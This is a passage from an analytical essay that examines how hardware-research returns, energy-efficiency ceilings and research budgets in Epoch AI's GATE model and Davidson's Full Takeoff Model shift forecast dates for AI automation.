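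The thirty-year column is more a test of the equation than a forecast. If spending grew 17% a year for thirty years, the hardware research budget would reach about $16 trillion, roughly a seventh of today's world output. The column also leaves out the ceiling on hardware efficiency and the lag of a year or two between the newest chips and the average chip in use.

### The same returns with a different spending exponent

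Raising λ from 0.14 to 0.25, with φ at its default, increases the gain from 1.21 to 1.32 OOMs after ten years and from 3.70 to 4.66 after thirty. That would bring the automation date forward by about one month and one year. But the change also raises the returns from 1.8 to 3.3. If φ also rises to 0.137, keeping the returns at 1.8, the gains are 1.22 and 3.77 OOMs, almost the same as with the defaults.

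Besides its effect through the returns, λ affects how quickly H's growth reaches its long-run rate. With returns of 1.8 and spending growth of 17%, long-run growth is 31%, and H is already growing nearly that fast, so the speed of the adjustment hardly matters. With returns of 5.2, long-run growth is more than three times today's rate, and λ matters a great deal.

The equation gives a simple measure of this speed. The doubling time of H moves from its starting value towards its long-run value, and the remaining gap halves every

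0.69 ÷ (λ × g) years

With returns of 5.2, the doubling time falls from two and a half years to about nine months. If λ is 0.14, half of that fall takes 29 years. The next table keeps the returns at 5.2 and compares GATE's λ for money with two higher values. The first, 0.4, is the chess estimate before Epoch AI converted it from labour to money. The second, two-thirds, is Davidson's rough best guess in an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*.

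| λ | φ | Years for the gap in doubling time to halve | Gain after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.0269 | 29 | 1.30 OOMs | 4.53 OOMs |
| 0.4 | 0.0769 | 10 | 1.49 OOMs | 6.35 OOMs |
| 0.67 | 0.128 | 6 | 1.71 OOMs | 7.80 OOMs |

All three rows have the same returns and progress today, yet after thirty years they differ by more than 3 orders of magnitude. Compared with GATE's defaults, the last row makes automation arrive six months earlier if it is ten years away and about four years earlier if it is thirty years away. Davidson also notes that when researchers duplicate more of one another's work, progress takes longer to respond to faster spending, even if the long-run growth rate is the same.

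Several decades of chip prices and research budgets give at least a rough estimate of the returns to hardware research. They are much less useful for estimating λ, because budgets grew fairly steadily and never jumped in a way that would show how fast progress responds. A forecast for the 2050s can therefore depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured for chips.

λ also determines how much the growth of spending matters. Davidson would be surprised if hardware research grew by less than 8% or more than 35% a year after the wake-up. With GATE's defaults, going from one end of that range to the other changes the ten-year gain only from 1.14 to 1.36 OOMs, worth less than three months. With λ at two-thirds and returns of 5.2, the same range runs from 1.30 to 2.98 OOMs, worth about twenty months. A planner or government that wanted to bring the date forward by paying for chip research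 would get very different results in these two cases.

### Today's rate of progress matters more in the near term

If H starts out growing at 40% a year, as in the 2023 to 2025 data, instead of 27.5%, the ten-year gain rises from 1.21 to 1.68 OOMs with λ and φ at GATE's defaults. This brings the automation date forward by almost six months, about three times the effect of raising φ from 0.0769 to 0.2. After thirty years the gain is 4.82 OOMs instead of 3.70, and this difference of 1.1 OOMs is about the same as the effect of raising φ over that period.

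For predicting an automation date within about the next ten years, measuring current chip progress accurately is more useful than estimating the returns to hardware research. The returns determine how that progress changes later, and they become important only if automation is far off.

The distinction also helps in interpreting results from the Full Takeoff Model, where higher returns make chips improve faster from the first year. Davidson's historical range for the returns is 4.3 to 7.1. If yearly budget growth switches from 5% to 17%, FLOP per dollar gains 1.57 OOMs over the next ten years at the low end of that range and 2.59 at the high end, a difference of about one year in the automation date. If both cases instead start from the same 26% growth rate in FLOP per dollar, the gains are 1.78 and 2.08 OOMs, and the difference shrinks to less than four months. About 70% of the apparent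 effect of the returns over that decade therefore comes from different assumptions about how fast chips are improving now.

### Epoch AI's two-decade result

For hardware, the calculations above support the claim in Epoch AI's GATE announcement that even modest returns to research allow the automation of most tasks within two decades. Raising φ to 0.2 reduces hardware progress over twenty years by about half an OOM, and the simulated economy could lose much more than that and still automate most tasks in that time.

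With the default settings, AI can do half of all tasks when the largest training run reaches about 10^33.2 effective FLOP, which is 7.5 OOMs above the starting point. Longer running time can replace up to 2.5 of those OOMs. Reaching that point in twenty years therefore takes average growth of 0.25 to 0.38 OOMs a year, far below the recent pace of about 1. GATE's planner also spends heavily on chips. Epoch AI reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its current level. A fiftyfold increase in spending adds somewhat less than 1.7 OOMs, because fast expansion raises costs.

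Epoch AI's statement is weak evidence about how sensitive the date is, because a run that reaches the threshold in eight years and one that takes nineteen would both satisfy it. The announcement doesn't give the values that count as modest, the share of tasks that counts as "most", or the year each simulation reaches the threshold. The simulations also lower the returns to hardware and software together, so the effect of hardware alone remains unknown. Epoch AI calls these findings early and says it is still working out how robust they are. The GATE paper lists the returns to research among the settings users can explore, but it reports no automation dates for different values.

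Users can measure the effect by running GATE once with the defaults and once with φ at 0.2 and θ at about 31.6. The second settings keep starting growth at 27.5% for the same budget. The difference in dates may not match the amounts calculated here, because the planner will probably change its spending in the second run and a two-month delay may not show up in GATE's one-year steps.

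## How much does a ceiling on hardware efficiency matter?

In the calculations so far, chips can improve forever. But both models include a ceiling, a level of hardware efficiency that research can approach but never pass. GATE lets users vary this ceiling by a factor of 10,000. Raising it from the lowest setting to the highest brings forward an automation date ten years away by about six weeks, and one thirty years away by eight or nine months. This again assumes that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. How progress slows as chips approach the ceiling matters more than where the ceiling is.

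### How GATE sets the ceiling

Even if chips were free, someone would have to pay for the electricity to run them. The energy that each operation uses and the price of energy therefore limit how much computation a dollar can buy. Epoch AI took this approach from Davidson's work on the Full Takeoff Model. With GATE's numbers, the calculation is:

5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP per dollar

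1.8 × 10^24 FLOP per dollar ÷ 10 years of use = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar

The figure of 5 × 10^15 is an estimate of the highest efficiency conventional chips could ever reach. The joules-per-dollar figure assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to one cent. At that price, a dollar would buy 100 kilowatt-hours, or 360 million joules.

Epoch AI rounds the result down to 10^23, which is 5 OOMs above the starting efficiency of 10^18. Users can choose any ceiling from 10^21 to 10^25, so the headroom runs from 3 to 7 OOMs. At the default ceiling, the computing capacity of an H100, which now costs $30,000 to $40,000, would cost about 30 cents, including ten years of electricity.

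### Where the energy limit comes from

The estimate for conventional chips comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) is the technology behind almost all digital chips. These chips use energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance of the wires × voltage²)

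The energy needed to switch a transistor has a theoretical minimum. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A transistor operating near this minimum would make too many errors, so Ho and colleagues assume that each switch takes between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules. They also assume that a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The low figure is for a bare multiplier circuit with a tenth of its roughly 300 transistors active, and the high figure includes control circuits and other overheads.

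The energy used by the wires grows with the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the paper considers 0.1 to 0.6, a range that alone changes the wiring energy by a factor of 36. With every assumption in the middle of its range, switching and wiring each take roughly 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation.

Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. For 16-bit operations, the estimate is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, about 207 times what an H100 achieves. The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

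### Does the derivation hold up?

GATE's starting point, the H100's 10^15 FLOP per second, counts 16-bit operations, but its ceiling is based on 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit operations. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. The GATE paper mentions the 16-bit limit, about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, but combines the 4-bit figure with the energy price to calculate the ceiling. Using the 16-bit figure lowers the ceiling to about 10^22 and the headroom from 5 orders of magnitude to about 4.

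The default may still be defensible. Nvidia's chips have already gained from shorter number formats, and Ho and colleagues cite proposals for training neural networks with only 4 bits. If 4-bit training works, the switch would be a real but one-time improvement, and part of the gain would disappear if training needed more operations to reach the same performance.

The headroom also includes some things that have little to do with chip physics. The next table breaks down the headroom using unrounded figures.

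| Source of the improvement | OOMs |
|---|---|
| More 16-bit operations per joule | 2.3 |
| Electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 | 1.0 |
| Chips so cheap that electricity is almost the only cost | 0.7 |
| **Headroom with 16-bit operations** | **4.0** |
| Change from 16-bit to 4-bit operations | 1.2 |
| **Headroom with 4-bit operations** | **5.2** |

Cheap electricity is the most doubtful assumption because, as Ho and colleagues point out, energy prices have fallen much more slowly than hardware prices. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 16-bit operations, the ceiling is about 10^21, the lowest value that GATE allows.

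The ten years of use are also inconsistent with the rest of GATE, where 30% of chips drop out each year and the average chip lasts a little over three years. A shorter life raises the ceiling because the calculation fixes the number of operations that a dollar buys over a chip's whole life. A chip that lasts a third as long must therefore perform three times as many operations per year. This adds about half an OOM to the ceiling and offsets part of the precision error.

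### Limits other than energy

Chips could stop improving well before they reach an energy limit, as the GATE paper acknowledges. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews limits in manufacturing, physical space, design effort and algorithms as well as energy. Epoch AI includes an adapted table of these limits but calculates the ceiling from energy alone.

Manufacturing costs currently matter more than electricity costs. Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. Reaching even the lower ceiling of 10^22 would require a chip with the H100's output to cost less than three dollars.

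Transistors may also stop shrinking. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that this will end GPU progress between 2027 and 2035, unless a fundamentally different technology arrives. If hardware efficiency grew at 27.5% a year from 2025 and then stopped, it would gain only 0.2 to 1.2 OOMs, far less than the minimum of 3 in GATE's range. The forecast is for peak GPU speed, and prices could keep falling after speeds level off, but GATE's range still leaves out a pessimistic case that Epoch AI itself has published.

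Moving data also takes energy, but to estimate the energy limit, Ho and colleagues mainly count the short wires inside a chip's arithmetic units. By their figures, fetching one bit from external memory on current hardware takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. If arithmetic reached its limit and memory did not improve, fetching one bit would take as much energy as roughly 1,500 operations. Chips would then have to reuse each piece of data far more often, or most of the energy would go into memory.

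Memory speed is already a constraint. *System Assumptions*, a reference page on machine-learning hardware, calculates that an H100 must perform about 295 operations for each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying large matrices easily meets this requirement. Generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time involves about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units sit idle almost all the time. Hennessy (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that running many calculations in parallel can hide delays in reaching memory but not a shortage of bandwidth.

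GATE's hardware efficiency is based on peak speed, which real workloads don't reach. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* says well-optimized workloads typically reach 35 to 50% of peak. If that share stayed constant, it would not affect the headroom, because it would lower today's efficiency and the ceiling by the same factor. But if arithmetic improves faster than memory, the share will probably fall, and GATE will overstate progress long before chips get near the ceiling.

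### Could new kinds of chip pass the limit?

Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only digital chips that represent information as electric charge, keep memory separate from processing, and lose most of the stored energy as heat each time they switch. It therefore excludes analog and optical computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing.

Reversible computing is the most direct way around the energy limit. A related technique, adiabatic switching, charges and discharges circuits gradually so that the chip can recover much of the energy. In a talk summary, Sandia National Laboratories (2023) argues that the ultimate limits of digital efficiency are still far away, but only for chips that use such methods. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis estimated that a modern logic gate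 may release a million times kT and said that many respected scientists consider reversible computing feasible but challenging.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the possible gains. If an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 6.5 OOMs more than Forethought's figure for today's chips. With GATE's electricity price and ten years of use, that would give a ceiling of about 10^27, a hundred times the highest value users can choose. Reversible chips could exceed this ceiling, because Landauer's principle applies only to operations that erase information.

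These estimates cover what physics permits, but not when anyone could build such chips. Ho and colleagues describe adiabatic switching as very hard to implement in digital CMOS. To affect the automation date, a new technology would also have to reach mass production before then and outperform CMOS, which engineers have refined for decades. The *Takeoff speeds report* leaves open whether progress in a new paradigm would be faster or slower than it is today. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, raises the possibility that very advanced AI could bypass the existing chip industry, for example through nanotechnology. That would matter more after most automation has happened than before it. The CMOS limit seems a reasonable basis for modeling an automation date within the next ten or twenty years.

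### How the ceiling slows growth

In GATE, the ceiling works through a slowing term that multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency:

slowing term = OOMs left below the ceiling ÷ OOMs of headroom at the start

At the start of a simulation the two numbers are the same, so the term equals 1 wherever the ceiling is, and a lower ceiling can't reduce today's rate of progress. Once half the headroom is gone, the term halves the growth in chip efficiency. With the default ceiling this happens at 10^20.5, when chips are about 300 times as efficient as now.

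However, the ceiling starts slowing growth immediately. The first tenfold improvement uses up one of the 5 OOMs, which cuts growth by 20%. The difficulty exponent φ cuts growth by another 16% over the same improvement. Adding the default ceiling therefore roughly doubles the rate at which hardware research gets harder in the early years.

The Full Takeoff Model has a similar mechanism. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the returns to hardware research shrink towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits. Each further doubling then takes a larger increase in research than it would if returns stayed constant.

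A simple calculation gives the size of the effect in GATE. Suppose that hardware efficiency would grow at a steady 27.5% a year without a ceiling, which is 0.1194 OOMs a year. Let D be the headroom and h the number of OOMs gained so far. With the slowing term:

yearly change in h = 0.1194 × (1 − h ÷ D)

The remaining headroom, D − h, therefore shrinks at a constant proportional rate of 0.1194 ÷ D a year, just as a radioactive substance decays. After t years, the gain is:

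h(t) = D × (1 − e^(−0.1194t ÷ D))

| Headroom | Gain after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 0.99 OOMs | 1.65 OOMs | 2.09 OOMs |
| 4 OOMs | 1.03 OOMs | 1.80 OOMs | 2.37 OOMs |
| 5 OOMs | 1.06 OOMs | 1.90 OOMs | 2.56 OOMs |
| 7 OOMs | 1.10 OOMs | 2.02 OOMs | 2.80 OOMs |
| No ceiling | 1.19 OOMs | 2.39 OOMs | 3.58 OOMs |

The mismatch in precision makes the ceiling ten times too high. Correcting it lowers the headroom from 5 OOMs to 4, which reduces the projected efficiency gain by 0.03 OOMs over ten years and 0.19 OOMs over thirty. At 1 OOM a year, these reductions delay the modeled date by only eleven days and a little over two months, respectively.

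Assuming steady underlying growth makes little difference to the results. With GATE's full research equation and research spending that grows 17% a year, headroom of 3, 5 and 7 OOMs gives gains of about 2.2, 2.7 and 3.0 OOMs after thirty years. These gains are slightly higher than those in the table, but the gaps between them are about the same.

Faster progress makes the ceiling more important, because chips use up the headroom sooner. If the underlying growth rate is 40%, as in the data for 2023 to 2025, the difference between 3 and 7 OOMs of headroom changes the automation date by almost three months if automation is ten years away and by more than a year if it is thirty years away. A very low ceiling also has a larger effect. With only 1 OOM of headroom, close to the most optimistic end of Epoch AI's forecast for transistors, chips gain 0.70 OOMs in ten years and 0.97 in thirty. Automation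 would then come about four months later than in the default case if it was ten years away, and nineteen months later if it was thirty years away.

### Gradual and abrupt limits

Chips might instead improve at full speed until they hit a limit and then stop. At 27.5% a year, they would use up 3 OOMs of headroom in 25 years, 5 OOMs in 42 years and 7 OOMs in 59 years. After ten years, the gain would be 1.19 OOMs in all three cases, so the ceiling would have no effect. After thirty years, the gain would be 3.00 OOMs with the lowest ceiling and 3.58 with the others.

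Over thirty years, an abrupt limit 3 OOMs away therefore allows more progress than GATE's gradual slowdown with 7 OOMs of headroom, which allows 2.80 OOMs. With 5 OOMs of headroom, an abrupt limit allows 1.02 OOMs more than a gradual slowdown, or about a year of growth at 1 OOM a year. This difference is larger than the effect of varying the ceiling across GATE's entire range. Yet GATE's documentation describes no setting for the shape of the slowdown.

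Cotra's earlier framework was closer to the abrupt version, with FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years and slowing only near its maximum. Epoch AI presents no data in favor of the gradual version. In a review of GATE, Greenblatt complains that it is unclear how the model's returns to software research fall near their limits, and the same question applies to hardware.

Past chip progress provides a rough test of GATE's slowing term. Davidson's estimates of the returns to hardware research fell by about 40% from 1970–2008 to 2008–2018. If the ceiling is 5 OOMs above 2025 chips, the slowing term implies a fall of a little under 50% between the midpoints of those periods. The two figures are fairly close, but many other things could have caused the decline, and the faster progress since 2023 doesn't fit the slowing term.

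### When the ceiling could rule out full automation

A low ceiling could prevent automation, rather than only delay it, if the training requirement is very high. GATE's default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP can be met under any permitted ceiling. To meet it, the largest training run has to grow by 10.8 OOMs, or by 8.3 if longer running time replaces 2.5 of them. Better algorithms can supply up to 4 OOMs before they reach their own default ceiling. A fiftyfold rise in spending on computing adds at most 1.7, and using more of the world's AI computation for training adds about 2. These total 7.7 OOMs, so hardware has to contribute only 0.6.

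At the top of GATE's range, 10^41, the training run must grow by 12.8 OOMs even with the longest running time. Hardware then has to supply 5.1 OOMs, slightly more than the default headroom. A ceiling of 10^21 would leave the world 2 OOMs short, and only a much larger economy could make up the difference. The ceiling therefore matters much more to a user who thinks full automation requires enormous training runs than to one who accepts the default requirement.

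### The separate limit from waste heat

GATE also limits the total amount of computation in the world, however cheap chips become, because all the energy that conventional chips use ends up as heat. Epoch AI assumes that computing could release at most 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year, or about 5 × 10^22 joules. That is a hundred times the world's current energy use. Multiplying by the limit for CMOS chips gives about 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year. The model applies this cap smoothly:

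usable computation = total computation ÷ (1 + total computation ÷ cap)

Heat reduces usable computation by about 1% when the total capacity of the world's chips is 1% of the cap, and by half when that capacity equals the cap.

The default cap on annual compute is too high to affect the automation date. Even if algorithms never improved, a training run of 10^36.5 FLOP would use less than 2% of one year's cap. Chips would also become unaffordable before the cap was reached. At the default efficiency ceiling of 10^23, buying enough chips to reach the cap would cost $2 quadrillion, about eighteen times today's annual world output, and less efficient chips would cost more.

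The cap could become a constraint much earlier if it is at the bottom of its range, 8.6 × 10^34, which combines today's energy use with a pessimistic estimate of chip efficiency. The same training run would then take 37 years of the world's entire computation if algorithms did not improve, but less than 4% of one year's computation if they became a thousand times as efficient.

Epoch AI's default also assumes that chips have already reached their best possible energy efficiency. If the world used H100s instead, computing would reach the heat limit at about 7 × 10^34 FLOP per year, below the bottom of the range. GATE does not track energy efficiency separately from cost, so the model would not account for this problem if chips became much cheaper without using much less power.

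The 1% limit on heat is a judgment about how much warming people would accept. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, and solar power in space another billionfold. Computers in space would not heat the Earth, so a civilization that built them could far exceed GATE's cap.

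## Does it matter how much is spent on hardware research at the start?

GATE's default budget for hardware research is $100 billion a year, and users can set it anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion. If automation is ten years away, going from one end of this range to the other shifts its date by six weeks to ten months, again assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year. A higher starting budget can make the date earlier or later, depending on what else stays fixed.

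### Where the $100 billion comes from

Epoch AI began with the 2022 research budgets of five companies. The last column of the table shows what each would have spent under the simple rule Epoch AI used to estimate the rest of the industry's spending.

| Company | Main business | Research budget, 2022 | Budget under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Designs and makes processors | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
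| TSMC | Makes chips for other companies | $5.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | $5.3 billion | $5.8 billion |
| AMD | Designs processors and AI chips | $5.0 billion | $4.4 billion |
| ASML | Makes lithography machines for chip factories | $3.4 billion | $3.5 billion |

The rule is a Zipf distribution, in which the second-largest firm spends half as much as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. With Intel at the top and about 100 firms doing significant research, the total is:

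$17.5 billion × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100) = $17.5 billion × 5.2 ≈ $90 billion

Epoch AI rounds this up to $100 billion and allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

The rule fits these companies fairly well, apart from TSMC. But the five budgets add up to only $37 billion, and more than half of the $90 billion comes from 95 firms for which Epoch AI gives no figures. The list also omits some large chip companies, such as Samsung and Qualcomm. The assumed number of firms makes little difference, since 50 firms would give $79 billion and 200 would give $103 billion. Intel's budget matters much more because the total is proportional to it.

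These budgets also predate most of the boom in AI chips. Nvidia's budget has probably grown a great deal since 2022, so the ranking may have changed.

### Whose research should count?

Intel spent more than three times as much on research as Nvidia in 2022, but Nvidia designed the H100, the chip GATE bases its hardware efficiency on. Much of Intel's research went into processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. A narrower count might include only Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. TSMC manufactures the H100, and ASML supplies TSMC's most advanced machines. The three companies together spent about $14 billion on research, close to the bottom of GATE's range.

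That count is probably too narrow, since it leaves out memory makers, other equipment suppliers and university research. The default of $100 billion is closer to Davidson's figure of $70 to $80 billion for the semiconductor industry. Davidson's widest category, all research on computing and electronics, comes to about $400 billion, so a starting budget of $1 trillion is hard to justify under any of these definitions.

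The choice of which research to count also affects how quickly the budget could grow. If only research on AI chips counts, the industry could multiply the budget several times by moving engineers from phone and computer chips to AI chips. If the whole industry's research counts, moving them adds nothing to the total, and the budget grows only if companies hire more engineers or pay them more.

The budget and the returns to research need to be based on the same definition of research spending. A user who starts from $14 billion should use returns of perhaps 2, the value that Nvidia's budget implies, rather than the industry-wide 5.2.

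### Why a higher start can speed progress up or slow it down

If the productivity constant θ stays at its default of 0.192, a tenfold larger starting budget multiplies starting growth by 10^0.14, raising it from 27.5% to 38% a year, and a tenfold smaller one lowers it to about 20%. If the budget then grows by 17% a year, chips gain 0.90 orders of magnitude over ten years from a start of $10 billion, 1.21 from $100 billion and 1.61 from $1 trillion. Compared with the default of $100 billion, starting at $1 trillion brings the automation date forward by about five months, and starting at $10 billion delays it by almost four.

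This calculation is right for a hypothetical in which the world spends more on hardware research than it does. Someone who is unsure how much the world spends now should instead recalibrate θ to match the observed rate of chip improvement, which is the same whatever the true budget is.

The online version of GATE probably recalibrates θ automatically. The GATE paper lists θ as a setting, but Epoch AI's online guide lists the starting growth rate instead and describes θ as a constant that fits the model to observed growth. The guide also replaces the difficulty exponent φ with the returns to research, set at 5.2. With λ at 0.14, that implies a φ of 0.0269 rather than the paper's 0.0769. The lower φ would remove the mismatch between returns to money and returns to researchers.

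With θ recalibrated, growth starts at 27.5% for every starting budget. What differs is how much room the budget has to expand. The lower of Davidson's two caps, 1% of world output, is $1.1 trillion in a $110 trillion economy. Once the budget reaches that cap, the pace of research rises by a factor of:

- (1,100 ÷ 10)^0.14 = 1.9 from a start of $10 billion
- (1,100 ÷ 100)^0.14 = 1.4 from a start of $100 billion
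- (1,100 ÷ 1,000)^0.14 = 1.01 from a start of $1 trillion

Now a higher starting budget means slower progress later, the reverse of the result with θ fixed. The next table shows the effect on chips under two assumptions about how the budget reaches the cap. It uses the paper's φ of 0.0769 and leaves out the ceiling on hardware efficiency and world economic growth. The lower φ implied by the guide would widen the gaps somewhat.

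| Starting budget | Recalibrated θ | Gain after 10 years if the budget grows 17% a year | Gain after 10 years if it jumps to the cap at once | Gain after 30 years if it grows 17% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.265 | 1.21 OOMs | 1.93 OOMs | 3.69 OOMs |
| $100 billion | 0.192 | 1.21 OOMs | 1.46 OOMs | 3.40 OOMs |
| $1 trillion | 0.139 | 1.10 OOMs | 1.10 OOMs | 2.80 OOMs |

When the budget grows gradually, starting budgets of $10 billion and $100 billion give identical results for about the first fourteen years, because progress depends only on how many times larger the budget has become, and both have grown by the same factor. The $100 billion budget then reaches the cap, while the $10 billion budget can grow for almost twenty-eight years in total. If the budget jumps instead, the starting amount matters immediately, because the $10 billion budget rises 110-fold and the $100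 billion budget only 11-fold.

With Davidson's higher cap of 3%, the factor from a $100 billion start would be 1.6 instead of 1.4.

All these effects are small because λ is small. At 0.14, doubling the pace of hardware research takes about 140 times the budget, or $14 trillion a year from the default start of $100 billion. With Davidson's rough estimate of two-thirds for λ, it would take less than three times the budget. Raising spending to the 1% cap would then speed up research by a factor of 5 from a $100 billion start and by a factor of 23 from a $10 billion start. A tenfold error in the starting budget is therefore a serious problem for a user who believes the higher λ.

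### Gradual growth or a sudden jump

The gradual case resembles the Full Takeoff Model, in which Davidson assumes that hardware research grows by about 17% a year after the wake-up. That rate is for research input adjusted for quality, so spending could grow faster if companies had to hire less experienced people or pay more for the same ones. As part of the case for a fast takeoff, Davidson also notes in Open Philanthropy's summary that AI investment in general starts so low that it could rise by one or two orders of magnitude very quickly.

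GATE's planner has no such schedule and does not have to start at the $100 billion a user enters. That figure affects the simulation mainly by helping to set θ. Epoch AI warns in its guide that investment near the start can therefore differ greatly from today's.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default settings put $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, into AI in 2025, somewhat more than the 20% in Epoch AI's announcement. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024.

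The planner spends so much because its decisions account for the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho argue that AI could take over much of that work. Getting that gain even a few years sooner can justify enormous spending now.

The share of the $25 trillion that goes to hardware research is not given. If it were a tenth, the hardware research budget would rise 25-fold and hardware would improve about 1.6 times as fast. GATE's formula for adjustment costs makes a year's chip purchases ten times as expensive as normal if they equal the existing stock of chips, but research spending has no such penalty. A research budget that rises elevenfold overnight improves chips as fast as one that took twenty years to reach the same level, provided the chips are equally advanced in both cases.

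Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, question this treatment of research as something money can buy. Benzell asks whether progress depends on a small number of exceptional people. Fradkin thinks enough talented people exist, but that it is hard to persuade them to move into AI research. They were discussing AI research, but chip design has the same problem. GATE's low λ makes large budgets inefficient, but it applies the same discount in the first year, when companies can only compete for existing engineers, and in the twentieth, when universities could have trained many more.

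An early surge in spending also leaves less time for hardware research to affect the outcome. In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho associate growth above 20% with AI that has automated about 30% of tasks, so automation is well underway within three years of the start. In three years, chips improve by about 0.36 orders of magnitude at 27.5% annual growth and 0.50 at 38%. That difference of 0.14 orders of magnitude takes an elevenfold rise in research spending, and it brings automation forward by less than two months.

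Assumptions about later research matter even less. If the budget jumps from $100 billion to the 1% cap on the first day, raising φ from 0.0769 to 0.2 reduces the gain over three years by only 0.03 OOMs, a delay of about eleven days at 1 OOM a year. Moving the ceiling from its highest to its lowest setting adds a delay of about eight days. GATE's one-year steps are too coarse to show either delay.

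Early purchases weaken the effect further, because about 40% of the chips that the planner buys in 2025 are still running three years later.

If GATE's dates barely respond to hardware research, it makes sense to check the investment path before drawing conclusions about the real world. Automation arrives within a few years in the model, partly because the planner spends over a hundred times as much as real companies do, and this could leave hardware research too little time to change the dates. With more realistic spending, automation would come later and hardware research would have longer to make a difference.

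### Making the planner more cautious

The optional "R&D wedge" (ξ) lowers the apparent return on research. The planner divides research spending by ξ when predicting what it will achieve. With ξ at 10, it expects $100 billion of research to accomplish what $10 billion really would. According to the GATE paper, Epoch AI's program computes the entire investment plan from these mistaken predictions, then runs the economy with the true research equation. The planner never revises its plan when chips improve faster than expected.

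In its online guide, Epoch AI writes that the wedge reduces the actual returns to research as well as the returns the planner perceives, and calls this "quite conservative". If that is correct, a wedge of 10 slows hardware progress by 28% even when the research budget stays the same, unless the program recalibrates θ to cancel the effect. Under the paper's description, progress slows only if the planner spends less.

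Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge barely changed total AI investment in 2025. The research equation helps to explain why. With λ at 0.14, dividing spending by ten reduces the predicted rate of progress by only 28%, and the apparent benefit of an extra dollar falls by the same proportion. If the value of faster progress stays the same, the planner's best research budget is multiplied by:

ξ^(−λ ÷ (1 − λ)) = 10^(−0.163) = 0.69

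A wedge of 10 cuts the research budget by about 31%, but this slows hardware progress by only 5% because large budgets are so inefficient. The wedge also doesn't apply to spending on chips, which the planner values as highly as before.

The paper's formula for the benefit of extra research omits a factor of 1/ξ. Taken literally, it would make an extra dollar of research look about seven times as valuable with a wedge of 10, which is the opposite of what Epoch AI intends.

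Doubt about automation itself has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho combined a wedge of 10 with a planner that sees a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. This reduced initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion, or about 80 times the $200 billion that companies spent on computing in 2024. Once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, the planner becomes certain that full automation is possible. The planner never doubts the research equation, so this setting leaves out uncertainty about the returns to chip research.

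Epoch AI's 2025 impact report puts AI investment under uncertainty higher, at over a fifth of world output. This figure may refer to later years of the simulation or to different settings. The report lists calibrating GATE with real-world data as further work.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons why real investors spend so much less than the planner, including expected regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, and the unknown cost of automating physical work. They can't tell which matters most, and they treat the spending gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as likely that the planner's knowledge and coordination are unrealistic. Benzell recommends replacing the planner's saving decisions with a saving rate that users choose. A similar setting for hardware research would let users start from an actual budget and choose how fast it grows,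 as they can in the Full Takeoff Model.

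## How do hardware assumptions change the speed of takeoff?

The calculations so far stop before AI does much of the research. After that point, better chips can run more AI workers that help design the next chips, and research can grow much faster than budgets. Hardware assumptions that moved the automation date by weeks or months then have larger effects. The returns to hardware research help determine whether progress can speed itself up, and the exponent λ determines how quickly.

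### How AI labour enters hardware research

In each step of a Full Takeoff Model simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks in hardware research if there are enough chips to run it, and human researchers move to the remaining tasks. The extra research raises FLOP per dollar, so the next training run is larger and AI can do more tasks.

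Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy describes two gains from automation. If AI takes over half the tasks, the people who used to do them can join the other half, which doubles the human labour on each remaining task. Companies can also run far more AI workers than the people they replaced. This raises output further, but only up to a point, because the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. If AI has automated a share x of the tasks, the total gain lies between two limits:

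smallest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3

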